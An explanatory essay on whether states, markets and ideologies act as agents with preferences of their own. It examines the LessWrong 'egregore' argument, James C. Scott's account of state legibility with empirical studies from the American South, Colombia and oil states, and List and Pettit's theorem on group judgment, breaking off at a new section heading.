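# Hypercreatures and Egregores: Whether Markets, States and Cultures Have Preferences of Their Own

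## The claim, its origin and its terms

An egregore, or hypercreature, is a large social system, such as a state, a market or an ideology, that seems to act as a being in its own right. "Egregore" began as an occult term for the spirit of a group, but writers who use it today need not believe in spirits. They hold that some social systems pursue goals that the people in them do not share, and that this talk of goals is more than a figure of speech. Some critics think it is only a figure of speech, while others think it is true of some systems and false of others.

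The argument in its best-known recent form comes from LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. On 8 March 2022 a member who writes as Valentine posted an essay there, "We're already in AI takeoff", in which he described political movements and conspiracy theories as living things that compete for human minds. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that he was not convinced. One commenter answered Alexander in numbered steps, which go roughly as follows:

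1. People do not foresee all the consequences of their actions, partly because much of their choosing is unconscious and partly because the world is too complicated.
2. In a society of billions these unforeseen effects combine into things larger than anyone can plan: "the economy", "culture", "the market", "democracy", "memes".
3. Such systems favour some goals that are often opposed to human preferences. The state, for instance, desires *legibility*: it wants people, land and names arranged so that officials can record, count, tax and control them, while people prefer arrangements that grow up by themselves. So the system is more than a sum of human desires and has "some qualities of being an actual separate agent with its own preferences".
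4. People keep harming themselves through such systems, above all in *multipolar traps*, where each party's best reply to the others produces a result that all of them dislike.

In a fifth step, the commenter draws a lesson for artificial intelligence. The commenter credits the point about legibility to Alexander, saying he "describes it perfectly" in *Seeing Like a State*. The political scientist James C. Scott wrote that book, published in 1998. Alexander reviewed it on his blog, and the commenter almost certainly means the review.

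Few people will dispute the first two steps. The argument depends mainly on the third, which is worded more cautiously than the names the commenter then suggests for the system: "hypercreature", "egregore", "Moloch" and "the devil". "Some qualities" of an agent could mean nearly all of them or only one.

### The two words

*Egregore* comes from the Greek *egrēgoros*, "wakeful". The Greek text of the Book of Enoch, a Jewish work of the last centuries before Christ, uses it for the Watchers, a class of angels of whom some rebelled. The Watchers were independent beings that no human group had made. Experimental Theology's *Enchantment, Emergence, and Egregores* (2025) dates the main change in meaning to the nineteenth century, when esoteric writers began to use the word for a "collective spirit" that a group generates. René Guénon, a French writer on esotericism, traced the new sense to the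 occultist Éliphas Lévi and said that Lévi had defended it with a false derivation from the Latin *grex*, "flock". But Mark Stavish, who published a book on egregores in 2018, thinks Lévi still meant the Watchers in *Le Grand Arcane* (1868). Lévi described egregores as terrible beings who "crush us without pity because they are unaware of our existence", and some people now talk about the economy in similar terms.

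By 1938 the word "egregore" was being applied to whole civilisations. Mažeikis (2025) recounts in *Neo-gnosticism and egregor* that the French writer Pierre Mabille used it that year for a group of people, or for the "energetic" thought they imagine in common, as something distinct from the individuals. He thought an egregore required a shared vision and a profound emotional upheaval.

The current secular sense drops that requirement. LessWrong's reference entry *Egregores* defines an egregore as a collective of persons "that seems to act like a being in its own right", with "America" and "Microsoft" as examples. It does not need legal standing or a clear membership, and it often works against the interests of its own people, as a parasite does. Mabille's egregore was a group whose members had felt something together, whereas the traders in a wheat market need not share any feeling, and most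 have never met. Anyone who calls a market an egregore therefore has to show that it has the unity Mabille could take for granted.

*Hypercreature* is much younger than *egregore*. Valentine's essay uses "hyperobject creatures" a few paragraphs before its first "hypercreature", so the word is probably a contraction. ("Hyperobject" is the philosopher Timothy Morton's term for things, such as global warming, that extend too far in time and space for anyone to see whole.) Valentine treats *hypercreature* and *egregore* as synonyms, but people who use the words disagree about what they cover. His first definition of a hypercreature is "attempted solutions to coordination problems", which are problems that people can solve only by acting together. LessWrong also counts Moloch as an egregore, and explains Moloch as the sum of all *failures* of coordination. A firm fits Valentine's definition well,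 and an arms race is the sort of thing that Moloch stands for, but it is far from obvious that the two have anything in common beyond the discomfort they cause.

### Agent, preference, divergence

This report uses *collective system* as a neutral name for any pattern of many people's behaviour that people speak of as one thing. Its *members* are the people whose behaviour makes it up. An *agent* is a system that represents its situation, has aims, and acts to bring the situation closer to those aims. A *preference* is a disposition to bring about one outcome rather than another across varied circumstances. Merely producing an outcome, as an earthquake produces rubble, is not enough to count as a preference.

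A thermostat set to 20 degrees barely meets these definitions. Something inside it varies with the temperature, and a switch turns on the boiler when the reading falls below the set point. If someone opens a window, the boiler runs for longer, so the disposition persists through at least one change of circumstance, though not through many. If someone puts a lamp beside the sensor, the house may freeze, because the thermostat registers only the temperature at the sensor and can only switch the boiler on or off.

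A chess program is a much stronger candidate for having preferences. It represents the whole board, searches through possible continuations, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move that scores best if its opponent replies well. It can do this from positions that have never occurred before, and if an opponent blocks one line of attack, it soon finds another. Most people would say that the program prefers winning to losing, though few would say that it minds losing.

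People mind whether their aims are met. They also have many aims at once, give up some of one to get more of another, and occasionally abandon an aim after thinking about it. People disagree about whether a preference must be *felt*, as a person's is, and the definition leaves that question open. Even without an answer, one can still ask whether a state or a market is more like the thermostat, more like the chess program, or like neither.

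*Divergence* occurs when a collective outcome differs from what the members want. In a traffic jam, for example, every driver wants to get home and none wants the jam. Divergence does not require the system to have wishes of its own.

### Three kinds of system

Firms, states, churches and clubs have decision procedures. Once a board votes or a minister signs, it is clear what the organisation decided, and minutes often record it. These organisations usually also have a list of who belongs.

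A market coordinates people through prices rather than a formal decision procedure. When frost destroys part of the coffee crop in Brazil, the price rises, some drinkers cut down, and growers elsewhere plant more. Together these changes look like a sensible response to a shortage, though nobody decided on it. The price passes information about scarcity to people who may know nothing of the frost.

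Cultures and ideologies have neither. They consist of beliefs, habits and phrases that people copy from one another, and it is often impossible to say who belongs. Most of Valentine's examples are of this kind: communism, Nazism, belief in a flat Earth, QAnon. One person may hold several at once. In the comments, Valentine added that a movement exists partly in its opponents, since they repeat its claims to object to them. This is a reasonable description of a slogan but would be a very odd one of a firm.

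The kinds also arose in different ways. *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023), a Crooked Timber essay on the large systems of modern life, describes local markets merging into a single market system, as the cells of a slime mould do, and state bureaucracies becoming sets of rules and categories that then replicated across the world. A single market system therefore raises different questions from a bureaucratic pattern that exists in two hundred copies.

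An answer that is right for one kind may therefore be wrong for another. If a firm is an agent because its board forms judgments and acts on them, nothing follows about the wheat market, which has no board. Similarly, if an ideology has something like aims because the versions that recruit well have displaced those that do not, that explains little about a firm founded last year, which has not had time to displace any rivals.

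The 2022 argument is weak here. Democracy is the only item in its second step with anything like a decision procedure, and the only example in its third step is the state, which has ministries, statutes and police. Even if the state wants legibility, the same conclusion about markets or memes needs a further argument. "America" in LessWrong's definition has a similar problem, because the name could mean a government, an economy or a way of life.

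### From an unwanted result to another will

Another commenter in the same thread quoted a passage from John Steinbeck's 1939 novel *The Grapes of Wrath*, in which tenant farmers learn that they must leave their land and that the bank is to blame. When they protest that a bank is only made of men, they are told that every man in the bank hates what it does, yet the bank does it anyway, so it must be something more than men. This is a simple version of the disputed inference that if the result is not what the members want, the system wants something else.

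A small example shows that the inference is invalid as it stands. Two shopkeepers in a village each decide whether to open on Sundays. Each would most like to open alone and take the other's customers (scored 4), then for both to stay closed and rest (3), then for both to open (2), and least of all to be the only one closed (1). The table gives the first shopkeeper's score and then the second's.

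| | Second opens | Second closes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First opens | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| First closes | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

Each shopkeeper scores one point more by opening, whatever the other does. So both open and get 2 points each, when they could have had 3 each by both staying closed. This is a multipolar trap with two parties. The result isn't what the shopkeepers want, but their own preferences explain it completely, so adding a third being that wants the shops open would explain nothing more.

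The parody *meditations on mot* makes a related complaint through a character called Carl, who blames a god, Mot, for the absence of mile-high skyscrapers, eternal youth and other products of advanced technology. His friend Allen objects that no unified force is holding technology back, because the absence of advanced technology is the default. In *Against Agents & Alienation*, Ramsahoye reports repeatedly meeting the habit that the parody mocks among intellectual acquaintances, who turn the state into a Leviathan, destructive competition into a demon called Moloch, and civilisation into a superorganism.

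Alexander is partly responsible for the demon, through his essay "Meditations on Moloch". The commenter quoted from that essay in support of the 2022 argument, but one of the quoted passages cuts the other way. Alexander says there that the image gets its power from a contrast: people who picture the system as an agent notice how far it is from being one. (He also says that Moloch wants us dead, so the commenter had some excuse.)

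The conclusion may still be true even though the inference is invalid. To support it, a defender needs evidence that the system finds another route to the outcome when one is blocked, which is what distinguishes the chess program from the earthquake. Valentine's example of tax returns comes closer to this than the Sunday shops do. Americans must file income tax returns every year, although the technology exists to spare them most of the work. Lobbying keeps the system as it is, and Valentine asks what agent opposes anyone who tries to change it. He says the chief executive of TurboTax would not keep the job without serving the larger creature's appetite. There is resistance in this case, and removing one person would probably not end it. But the resistance may come from a firm with a board and a budget, or simply from people who would lose money, and the example gives no way to tell either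 of these from a larger creature.

A group also need not diverge from its members to be an agent. If a cooperative can be an agent at all, it can be one even when its committee always does what the members want, because it may still make plans, carry them out and revise them when they fail.

### Four answers, and what would decide between them

One answer is that organised groups are agents, because their procedures turn members' judgments into judgments and aims that belong to the group. Another is that institutions and ideas acquire goals through selection, much as organisms did, because the ones that happened to promote their own survival are the ones still here. A more permissive answer draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the practice of predicting a system by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. On this view, a system is an agent if such predictions reliably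 succeed. The sceptical answer is that there are only people and the incentives they face, and that "the market wants" is shorthand.

Someone could consistently accept the first of these answers for firms, the second for religions and the sceptical one for markets. The answers differ on four questions.

A system that has preferences should make fairly consistent choices. If it favours A over B, B over C and C over A, one cannot identify any of the three as its goal. A person may be a little inconsistent and still have preferences, so it matters how inconsistent a system is and whether it has any means of correcting the inconsistency.

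Do a group's choices differ from those its members would make? The cooperative above may be an agent, but its members' preferences are enough to explain what it does. The sceptic's position is harder to defend if a group regularly makes choices that few of its members would have made, especially if no trap like the shopkeepers' explains them.

One test of whether a group has aims of its own is whether they outlast its members. A ministry may replace all its officials over forty years and still pursue the same policy. Defenders of group agency and of selection both take such persistence as evidence for their side. A sceptic will reply that the salaries, promotion rules and law stayed the same, so the new officials faced the same incentives. Telling these explanations apart requires cases in which the people and the incentives both changed but the aim did not.

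Another question is whether having preferences requires a mind. LessWrong leaves it unclear whether egregores have minds, but notes that a human mind is itself a collective of neurons. This comparison shows that something made of many parts can have a mind, but it gives no reason to think that the parts of a market or a ministry are arranged in a way that produces one. A reader who thinks that preferring something ultimately means caring how things turn out could accept that a state is consistent, independent of its members and long-lived, and still deny that it prefers anything.

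## What the state wants in Scott's Seeing Like a State

The state's desire for legibility, the only example in the 2022 argument, goes back to James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State*. The book is mostly about why twentieth-century governments of very different kinds forced large improvement schemes on people and left many of them worse off. Scott's explanation begins with how little officials know about the land and people they govern, and how they change both to learn more.

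### Counting trees

Scott's first case is the forestry that officials developed in Prussia and Saxony in the eighteenth century. German princes drew income from timber and wanted to know how much they could cut each year without using up the forest. Nobody could tell this by looking at an old mixed wood, so foresters marked out sample plots, defined five size classes of tree, and estimated the timber in each class from the formula for the volume of a cone. In one method Scott describes, assistants walked through a plot with nails in five colours, one for each class, and drove a nail of the right colour into every tree. They then counted the missing nails of each colour to find the number of trees in each class. By adding assumptions about growth, the foresters calculated tables of the largest cut the forest could sustain.

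The tables covered only what the prince could sell. Villagers fed leaves to their animals, gathered nuts, tanned hides with bark and made medicines from roots, but none of this brought the prince any money. While the foresters were only counting, the omission did little harm. Then they began to replace the old woods with ones that were easier to count, planting a single species, Norway spruce or Scots pine, in straight rows of trees of the same age. Crews could look after such a wood by following a few rules, and merchants could buy logs of nearly equal size.

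Scott retold this history in an essay for Cato Unbound, an online journal of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. For nearly a century, he says there, the planted forests supplied timber steadily and cheaply. The trouble came with later plantings. In the book he quotes a German forester's estimate that two or three generations of pure spruce cost 20 to 30 per cent of production. The first generation had grown in soil that the old wood had built up. By clearing out undergrowth and dead timber, the foresters had removed much of the plant and animal life that went on building it. Trees of one species and one age were also more vulnerable to storms and disease. (Scott connects the German word *Waldsterben*, "forest death", with this decline. But the word became common only in the 1980s, when Germans feared that air pollution was killing their woods, so it is poor evidence about spruce.)

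### Names and plots

Until at least the fourteenth century most Europeans had no permanent surname. A man might be known as John the miller, and his son as Thomas, John's son. Such names were enough for neighbours, but a tax collector from the city had trouble identifying people by them. In 1427 the government of Florence tried to record the name, age, residence, land and wealth of everyone in its territory. About a third of households in the city gave a second name, compared with a fifth in the smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside. Scott takes this pattern as a sign of the government's reach, because people had second names roughly to the degree that they dealt with officials. The Tuscans knew what the survey was for and defeated it, largely by stalling.

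Four centuries later, in 1849, Narciso Clavería, the Spanish governor of the Philippines, imposed surnames by decree. Local officials gave them out by the page from a catalogue he had ordered, so in some towns nearly every family got a name beginning with the same letter.

A cadastral map shows each plot of land, and its register records who owns the plot and owes tax on it. To show what such a map omits, Scott imagines a village that reassigns its fields among the families every seven years. After the main harvest, anyone may graze animals on the stubble. A tree belongs to the family that planted it, but anyone may gather the fruit that falls. Every villager understands these rules, but they would be hard to draw on a map. The surveyor has to enter one owner for each plot, and the courts then enforce the entry. The rights to graze and gather disappear in law, though people may go on exercising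 them for years. The surveyor has then changed the land rights he came to record, much as the foresters changed the forest.

People sometimes want officials to be able to find them. The road between Durham and Guilford in Connecticut is called the Guilford Road in Durham and the Durham Road in Guilford, and several other towns also have a Durham Road. It is Route 77 on state maps. Scott points out that anyone bleeding beside it after a crash would need the ambulance dispatcher to know which Durham Road it was. The 2022 commenter's contrast between what the state wants and what people prefer is too simple even for Scott's examples.

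### Resettlement in Tanzania

Scott blames the worst harm on schemes that set out to remake a whole society. One was the resettlement of rural Tanzania. President Julius Nyerere wanted scattered farming families to live in villages, where the government could provide schools, clinics and clean water and teach them modern, partly communal farming. Few people moved when he asked them to, and in late 1973 he made it compulsory. By 1976 officials had moved at least five million people, and in many places they burned or pulled down the old houses so that nobody could go back.

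Officials put many of the villages along roads, where lorries and inspectors could reach them easily. Scott cites an estimate that about 60 per cent of the new villages stood on semi-arid land unfit for permanent cultivation, so farmers had to walk a long way to usable fields. Between 1973 and 1975 Tanzania spent so much on imported food that, by Nyerere's own reckoning, the money would have bought every family a cow. There was a drought in the same years, so the import bill does not directly measure the cost of resettlement.

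The move also made much of what the farmers knew useless. Scott calls this kind of knowledge *metis*, a Greek word for cunning or practical intelligence. People acquire it through long practice in one place and can seldom write it down in full. His best example comes from a Malaysian village where red ants had infested a mango tree. An old man there knew that small black ants would attack the red ones, and that the black ants liked to lay their eggs in the curled dry leaves of a certain palm. He laid out such leaves where the black ants lived, waited for the eggs, and then propped the leaves against the mango tree. The black ants got rid of the red ones. He could not have learned this from an agricultural manual, and it might have been useless in another village with other ants.

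Disasters on the Tanzanian scale need four things together, according to Scott:

1. Officials have simplified nature and society enough to administer them from a distance.
2. Planners hold a *high-modernist* ideology, a great confidence that experts can redesign social life on scientific lines.
3. An authoritarian state is willing and able to use force to carry out the design.
4. Civil society is too weak to resist.

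Legibility on its own is therefore fairly harmless, and a government can use the same register for vaccination or conscription. A blog essay on Scott's view of planners, *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), concludes that he objects to authoritarian power rather than to science.

### Who does the wanting

Scott often writes as though the state itself had aims. He opens the book by asking why the state has always seemed to be the enemy of people who move around, such as nomads, vagrants and runaway slaves. In Cato Unbound he says the state could not see the real forest for the commercial trees, and he describes the naming of citizens as "a purposeful state mission". Taken literally, these passages support the commenter's view.

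Elsewhere Scott attributes the aims to officials. He remarks on how little "the pre-modern state actually knew" about its society, and begins his next sentence with "State officials", as if the two phrases meant the same thing. In the forest case the revenue went to a prince. Scott imagines that the French tax on doors and windows came from one clever person who realised that an assessor could judge the size of a house by walking round it. Jacob Levy, a political theorist who wrote a letter to Cato Unbound about the essay, thinks this interest in particular agents runs through nearly all of Scott's work. Levy says it can be hard to find an agent in Michel Foucault's writing on power, whereas Scott finds agency everywhere, in both rulers and ruled.

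The book also supports a reading in which the aims come from an ideology. In summing up his four conditions, Scott says that legibility provides the capacity for social engineering and that high modernism "provides the desire". The authoritarian state contributes only the determination to act on it. His high modernists include Lenin, the architect Le Corbusier, the New York planner Robert Moses, the Shah of Iran and Nyerere, who would have agreed on little else. If the desire belongs to high modernism, the commenter has misidentified the being with its own goals. The candidate would instead be a body of ideas that crossed frontiers, and any one state would be merely a place where it took hold.

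Ideology explains Tanzania much better than Florence, since the Florentine survey of 1427 came centuries before high modernism and was meant to provide taxes and soldiers. Ordinary registers could reflect what the state wants or what its officials want, and Scott's wording doesn't settle which, because he moves between the two without comment. More helpful is his closing reply in Cato Unbound, where he says that legibility is a capacity, neither good nor bad in itself, and that everything depends on what it is for. People with quite different ambitions all want money, so knowing that they want it tells us little about them. The same may be true of governments that want registers.

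### Firms and landlords

Scott says that large-scale capitalism imposes grids and uniformity just as much as states do, except that for capitalists "simplification must pay". Timothy Lee, a technology-policy scholar, gave the film studios as an example in his reply to Scott in Cato Unbound. A 1998 law gave copyright holders a veto over the design of devices that play their films. The studios used it to require that DVD players perform only a permitted list of operations, which is why most players would not skip the commercials. This reduced the many things a customer might do with a film to a few that the studios could count and charge for.

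This is a problem for the 2022 argument, because if the pursuit of legibility shows that a state is a being with preferences, it shows the same of a film studio. A more ordinary explanation for both is that people who manage large numbers of strangers from a distance need a short description of each one.

Donald Boudreaux, an economist, defended standardisation because it lets strangers cooperate. American banks, for instance, use Social Security numbers, which the government issued for its own purposes, to check whether an applicant pays his debts. Boudreaux is a libertarian, but he raised a difficulty for his own side by asking why, if ignorant governments leave people free, freedom and capitalism did not flourish in the centuries when governments knew almost nothing. Lee answered that Boudreaux had said too little about compulsion. Internet addresses are highly standardised, yet most of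 the people who adopted them did so voluntarily, and a user can keep several identities or none. Scott largely accepted this distinction between voluntary and compelled standardisation, though he thought coercion was a matter of degree. He offered language as the best example of something people standardise with very little coercion.

The economic historian Bradford DeLong raised the objection to Scott that matters most for the question of who wants what. In 542 the emperor Justinian complained that private persons were drawing his soldiers away to work for them. Great landlords employed such men to intimidate their tenants. One such landlord, Flavius Apion, at one time headed Justinian's administration in the East. DeLong quotes a letter to Apion from a tenant called Anoup, who had borrowed 15 gold coins after his cattle died. Anoup calls himself a slave, though he was not one, and begs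 for mercy. Evidently, the emperor's ignorance of the countryside had not made Anoup free. It also isn't clear what "the Roman state" wanted here, since Justinian wanted to know what was happening on the great estates and the head of his bureaucracy had good reason to keep him from finding out.

### Similar registers under unlike governments

The strongest version of the claim is that states prefer legibility no matter who runs them. The variety of governments that have sought legibility supports this. Florence was a republic, the German princes were absolute rulers, Clavería served a colonial empire and Nyerere was a socialist. In the twentieth century, Iran, Turkey and Thailand made surnames compulsory.

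Thomas Brambor, Agustín Goenaga, Johannes Lindvall and Jan Teorell measured this spread in *The Lay of the Land* (2020). For 85 states, from 1789 onwards, they recorded when each acquired a regular census, statistical yearbooks, civil registers of births and deaths, population registers, and a government statistical agency. They combined these five institutions into an index of "information capacity" using a method from educational testing, which treats each institution as an exam question, some harder than others, and estimates a state's ability from its answers.

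There is also some evidence that states can reach the same result by different means, the flexibility that separates a preference from a mere effect. According to Scott in Cato Unbound, Burma, Indonesia and Malaysia never adopted permanent surnames but have moved to more modern means of identifying people. When French peasants built houses with fewer windows to escape the window tax, the government could recover the money by raising the rate on each remaining window.

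But resemblance among states has several possible causes. Governments copy one another, as they copied German forestry, and they all need taxes and soldiers. War may also have removed states that could not raise enough of either. Brambor and his co-authors also found that the index depends partly on who holds power. Extensions of the right to vote went with higher information capacity, while increases in political competition did not. If states wanted legibility regardless of who controlled them, it is unclear why the electorate should matter.

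A state's knowledge is an uncertain guide to what anyone in it wants. Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang, in *Legibility and the Informational Foundations of State Capacity* (2017), measured legibility by how accurately national censuses record people's ages. Where records are poor, many people give a round number, so far too many are recorded as exactly 40 or 50. The measure is ingenious because it needs only the census itself. But a government that badly wants good records and cannot afford them gets the same poor score as one that does not care. Finding out what people want requires cases in which they could have had better records and chose not to.

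### The American South

During Reconstruction, after the Civil War, the federal army occupied much of the defeated South, and former slaves voted. Suryanarayan and White (2020), in *Slavery, Reconstruction, and Bureaucratic Capacity in the American South*, argue that when Reconstruction ended, white elites deliberately weakened the bureaucracy, because a government that could not assess property could not tax it heavily, whoever won later elections. Poorer whites, who might have gained from public spending, joined these elites to protect their racial status.

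The study covers 914 counties in the eleven former Confederate states. County taxes averaged $1.18 a head in 1870 and $0.85 in 1880. One analysis in Suryanarayan and White's online appendix allows for an undercount in the 1870 census and controls for factors including farm values, land inequality and railways. In 1870, taxes were higher where slavery had been more widespread (a coefficient of 0.10 on standardised variables, with a standard error of 0.03). By 1880 the coefficient was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. Chacón and Jensen (2017) found a similar pattern with a triple-difference design, which measures how changes over time differed between counties with many and few Black voters, and whether that difference was larger where the army was present. Taxes rose more in the occupied counties with many Black voters, and later fell further.

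Suryanarayan and White use two other measures to test whether officials knew less, since lower taxes alone do not prove it. The first is the rounding of ages in the 1880 census, on an index where 100 means no rounding. The counties averaged 132, and the highest score was 265. The second is the number of government employees per head. If cross-class white coalitions were the cause, then in counties where slavery had been common, greater inequality among whites should go with more rounding and fewer employees. The table gives the estimated interaction for three measures of inequality, with standard errors in brackets.

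| Inequality among whites | Rounding of ages | Government employees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By occupation | 1.5 (1.6) | −0.18 (0.07) |
| By land | 3.3 (1.5) | −0.05 (0.06) |
| By share without real property | −0.4 (1.5) | −0.22 (0.07) |

The theory predicts positive numbers in the middle column and negative ones on the right. Rounding fits the prediction with one measure of inequality and employment fits it with the other two, but no measure gives a clear result for both. Also, the federal government ran the census, so errors in it are only indirect evidence about what county and state governments wanted to know. The evidence that taxes fell is considerably better than the evidence that records got worse.

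The rules of assessment are more direct evidence of a preference for ignorance. Mississippi landowners reported the value of their own land until 1870, when the Republican government gave the job to county assessors. When the Democrats returned to power in the mid-1870s, they cut property taxes and restricted county officials' power to levy them. Georgia's Republicans left self-assessment largely alone, and taxes there stayed low. The preference was also older than Reconstruction. According to an interview on the history site Bunk, the Southern colonies did not assess the value of land before the Revolution, while the Northern ones had elaborate systems for it. Because of this ignorance, according to Waldner, Blinderman and Mickey (2024), the commission that South Carolina's Republicans set up to buy land and sell small plots to former slaves and poorer whites had to work from inaccurate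 surveys and faulty title records. The people it was meant to help, like Anoup, would have been better off with a government that knew more.

Some people resisted taxation with violence. The economist Trevon Logan found that an extra dollar of county tax per person in 1870 raised the likelihood of a violent attack on Black politicians by more than 25 per cent, and that taxes later fell most where such attacks had happened.

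After Reconstruction, the planters and their allies controlled the Southern legislatures and chose the officials. If a state's preference is whatever its government persistently does, these states preferred to know less. A defender of the strongest version can reply that the states did want legibility, but that the planters had captured them and stopped them from getting it. That reply makes the claim nearly impossible to test, since every indifferent state will then count as captured.

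### Half-informed in Colombia

Colombian landowners were more selective about what they let the state record. *One-Eyed State* (Sánchez-Talanquer 2020) points out that registration gives owners legal proof that the land is theirs, even though it also exposes them to taxes, the usual explanation for why they avoid it. When the Liberal Party twice attempted land reform, owners in municipalities that supported the rival Conservatives had reason to want that proof quickly. Registration rose disproportionately in those municipalities compared with elsewhere, but tax revenue lagged behind because the registers systematically understated the land's value.

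So the government learned who owned the land, which protected the owners, but not what the land was worth, which would have cost them money. Some of the Colombian state's ignorance also came from war. Ch, Shapiro and colleagues (2018), in *Endogenous Taxation in Ongoing Internal Conflict*, argue that internal conflict let groups with local power capture the institutions that tax property and record titles. Outdated records have persisted into recent times. Colombia One's *Colombia’s Property Tax Surge Sparks a National Debate Over Who’s to Blame* describes land data that had not been revised for decades in many areas, and a political row over tax bills after the government updated the data for more than 500 municipalities.

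These cases are evidence against a general desire for legibility, and they also show that legibility isn't a single thing. The same register may record both a title and a valuation, and a person may want the title recorded but fear the valuation.

### States with oil

If governments want legibility mainly for revenue, those that can fund themselves from oil should pursue it less. Fabian Bornhorst, Sanjeev Gupta and John Thornton studied 30 oil- and gas-producing countries in *Natural Resource Endowments and the Domestic Revenue Effort* (2009). They found that each extra percentage point of national income that a government received from oil and gas was associated with a drop of about 0.2 points in its other revenue. The finding is about taxes rather than records, and a government might keep good records without using them to tax.

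In *The Price of Wealth* (1997), the political scientist Kiren Aziz Chaudhry described how the Saudi government dropped most taxes when oil revenue surged in the 1970s, and let the offices that had collected them decline. When oil prices collapsed in the 1980s and the government needed taxes again, it could no longer collect them. A government that valued information about its people for its own sake would probably have kept those offices.

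One country's history cannot settle the matter, but it agrees with the Southern and Colombian cases. Rulers and officials want the information that serves their purposes, and they neglect or obstruct the rest. Because many governments share some purposes, above all taxing and raising armies, their registers look alike. Kuwait has no personal income tax, but in 1982 it created a central authority to register all residents, and each has a numbered civil identity card. Its officials need to know which residents are citizens with a claim to benefits and which are foreigners on work permits, but they have much less need to know what each one earns.

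## The view that organised groups are agents with preferences of their own

Scott moves between what a state wants and what its officials want without explaining how the two could differ. In *Group agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit (2011) offer one explanation. They argue that a firm, court, party or state can hold judgments and aims that few or none of its members hold. They do not believe in a group spirit. Their argument starts from what happens when people with sensible opinions vote on several connected questions.

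### A vote about a safety device

Pettit's best-known example is an employee-owned company deciding whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. The employees agree beforehand to buy the guard if the danger is serious, the guard would work and each of them can bear the loss, and otherwise to keep the money. Suppose there are three employees, and each doubts a different one of these premises.

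| | Is the danger serious? | Would the guard work? | Is the loss bearable? | Give up the rise? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three employees reason correctly and conclude that they should keep the rise, but each premise for giving it up wins by two votes to one. If they vote on the premises and let the conclusion follow, the company gives up the rise, even though none of them favours doing so. If they vote on the rise directly, the company keeps it, although each reason for giving it up has majority support.

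The Sunday shopkeepers also got a result that neither wanted, but they got it by competing. The employees have nothing to compete for, and they would still cast these votes even if they were devoted friends who wanted only what is best for the company.

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) discusses a problem that lawyers noticed first. In an example it takes from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, three judges must decide whether a defendant has broken a contract. Two of them think the contract was valid, and two think the defendant did what it forbade, but only one thinks both. So the defendant loses if the judges vote on each issue separately and wins if they vote directly on his liability.

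Groups often can't vote only on conclusions and leave the reasons alone, because an earlier decision has become a premise of the one they face now. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Unless it is willing to borrow, its earlier votes commit it to those cuts, whatever the members now think. It could not draw up a budget if it ignored those votes.

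### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem concerns a group of two or more people who judge at least two independent claims, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its denial. Each member's judgments are *complete* (for every claim, the member accepts either it or its denial), *consistent* (never both) and *deductively closed* (the member also accepts whatever follows from them, among the claims under discussion). We want a rule that turns these judgments into group judgments with the same three properties. List and Pettit place three conditions on the rule:

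- *Universal domain.* The rule works for every possible combination of such judgments.
- *Anonymity.* It makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
- *Systematicity.* The group's verdict on a claim depends only on the members' verdicts on that claim, and depends on them in the same way for every claim.

No rule meets all three conditions and always yields complete, consistent and deductively closed judgments.

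Anonymity and systematicity together mean that the group's verdict on a claim depends only on how many members accept it. The proof uses a group of three, in which one member accepts both P and Q, another accepts only P, and the third accepts only Q. P, Q and "not both P and Q" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three claims or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has rejected "not both P and Q", so completeness requires it to accept "P and Q". But P follows from "P and Q", and the group has rejected P.

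For a larger odd number, we add members in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both. Each pair gives one more supporter to each of the three claims, so the argument still works. With an even number, let half the members accept "P and Q" and half reject it. The rule must then accept both the claim and its denial, or neither. (The theorem resembles Kenneth Arrow's better-known one about combining rankings, and List and Pettit (2004), in a second paper called *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, compare the two.)

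Systematicity is the condition most open to doubt, as List and Pettit admit. People often let their answer to one question follow from their answers to others, and a group that does this breaks the condition. The theorem is therefore most useful for showing what a group can give up to stay consistent.

### What a group can give up

A group can give up universal domain and hope that its members' opinions fall into a convenient pattern. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a single line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side and those who say no are all on the other. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose judgments are consistent. The three employees cannot form such a line, because whoever stands in the middle is the only one to say no to some question. Discussion may bring members' opinions closer together, but List and Pettit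 see no good reason to expect it to produce this pattern, even on a panel of experts.

A group that gives up anonymity can let one person decide. Company directors have something like this power, though shareholders can revolt. A group run this way loses the benefit of what its other members know. Its judgments are also those of the person in charge, so there is no need to suppose that the group has any of its own.

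Giving up completeness means requiring very large majorities. If there are *k* questions, a majority of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* on each guarantees consistency. The three employees have four questions, so they need a majority of more than three quarters, which means all three must agree. They would agree to keep the rise but have no common view about the danger, the guard or the loss. That might do no harm in this case, but a group that always needed so much agreement would rarely get anything done.

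List and Pettit prefer to give up systematicity, so that the answers to some questions settle the others. The same votes can then lead to different outcomes, depending on the rule. If the premises settle the conclusion, the employees lose their rise. If the conclusion settles the premises, they keep it and have to reject at least one premise, but the rule doesn't determine which. They could also adopt the consistent set of answers that differs least from the ones they gave. Here A's, B's and C's answers tie, each differing from the other two ballots in four places, while accepting everything differs from the three ballots in six. The employees keep their rise under all three of the tied sets.

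The drawback is that members may disagree about which questions are the premises. An employee who is certain that the company should keep the rise may start from that conclusion and infer that one of the arguments for giving it up must be flawed.

The theorem also allows a group to give up consistency or deductive closure. List and Pettit reject both options, because judgments are of little use in deciding what to do if they contradict each other, or would once someone drew the obvious conclusion from them.

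### From judgments to preferences

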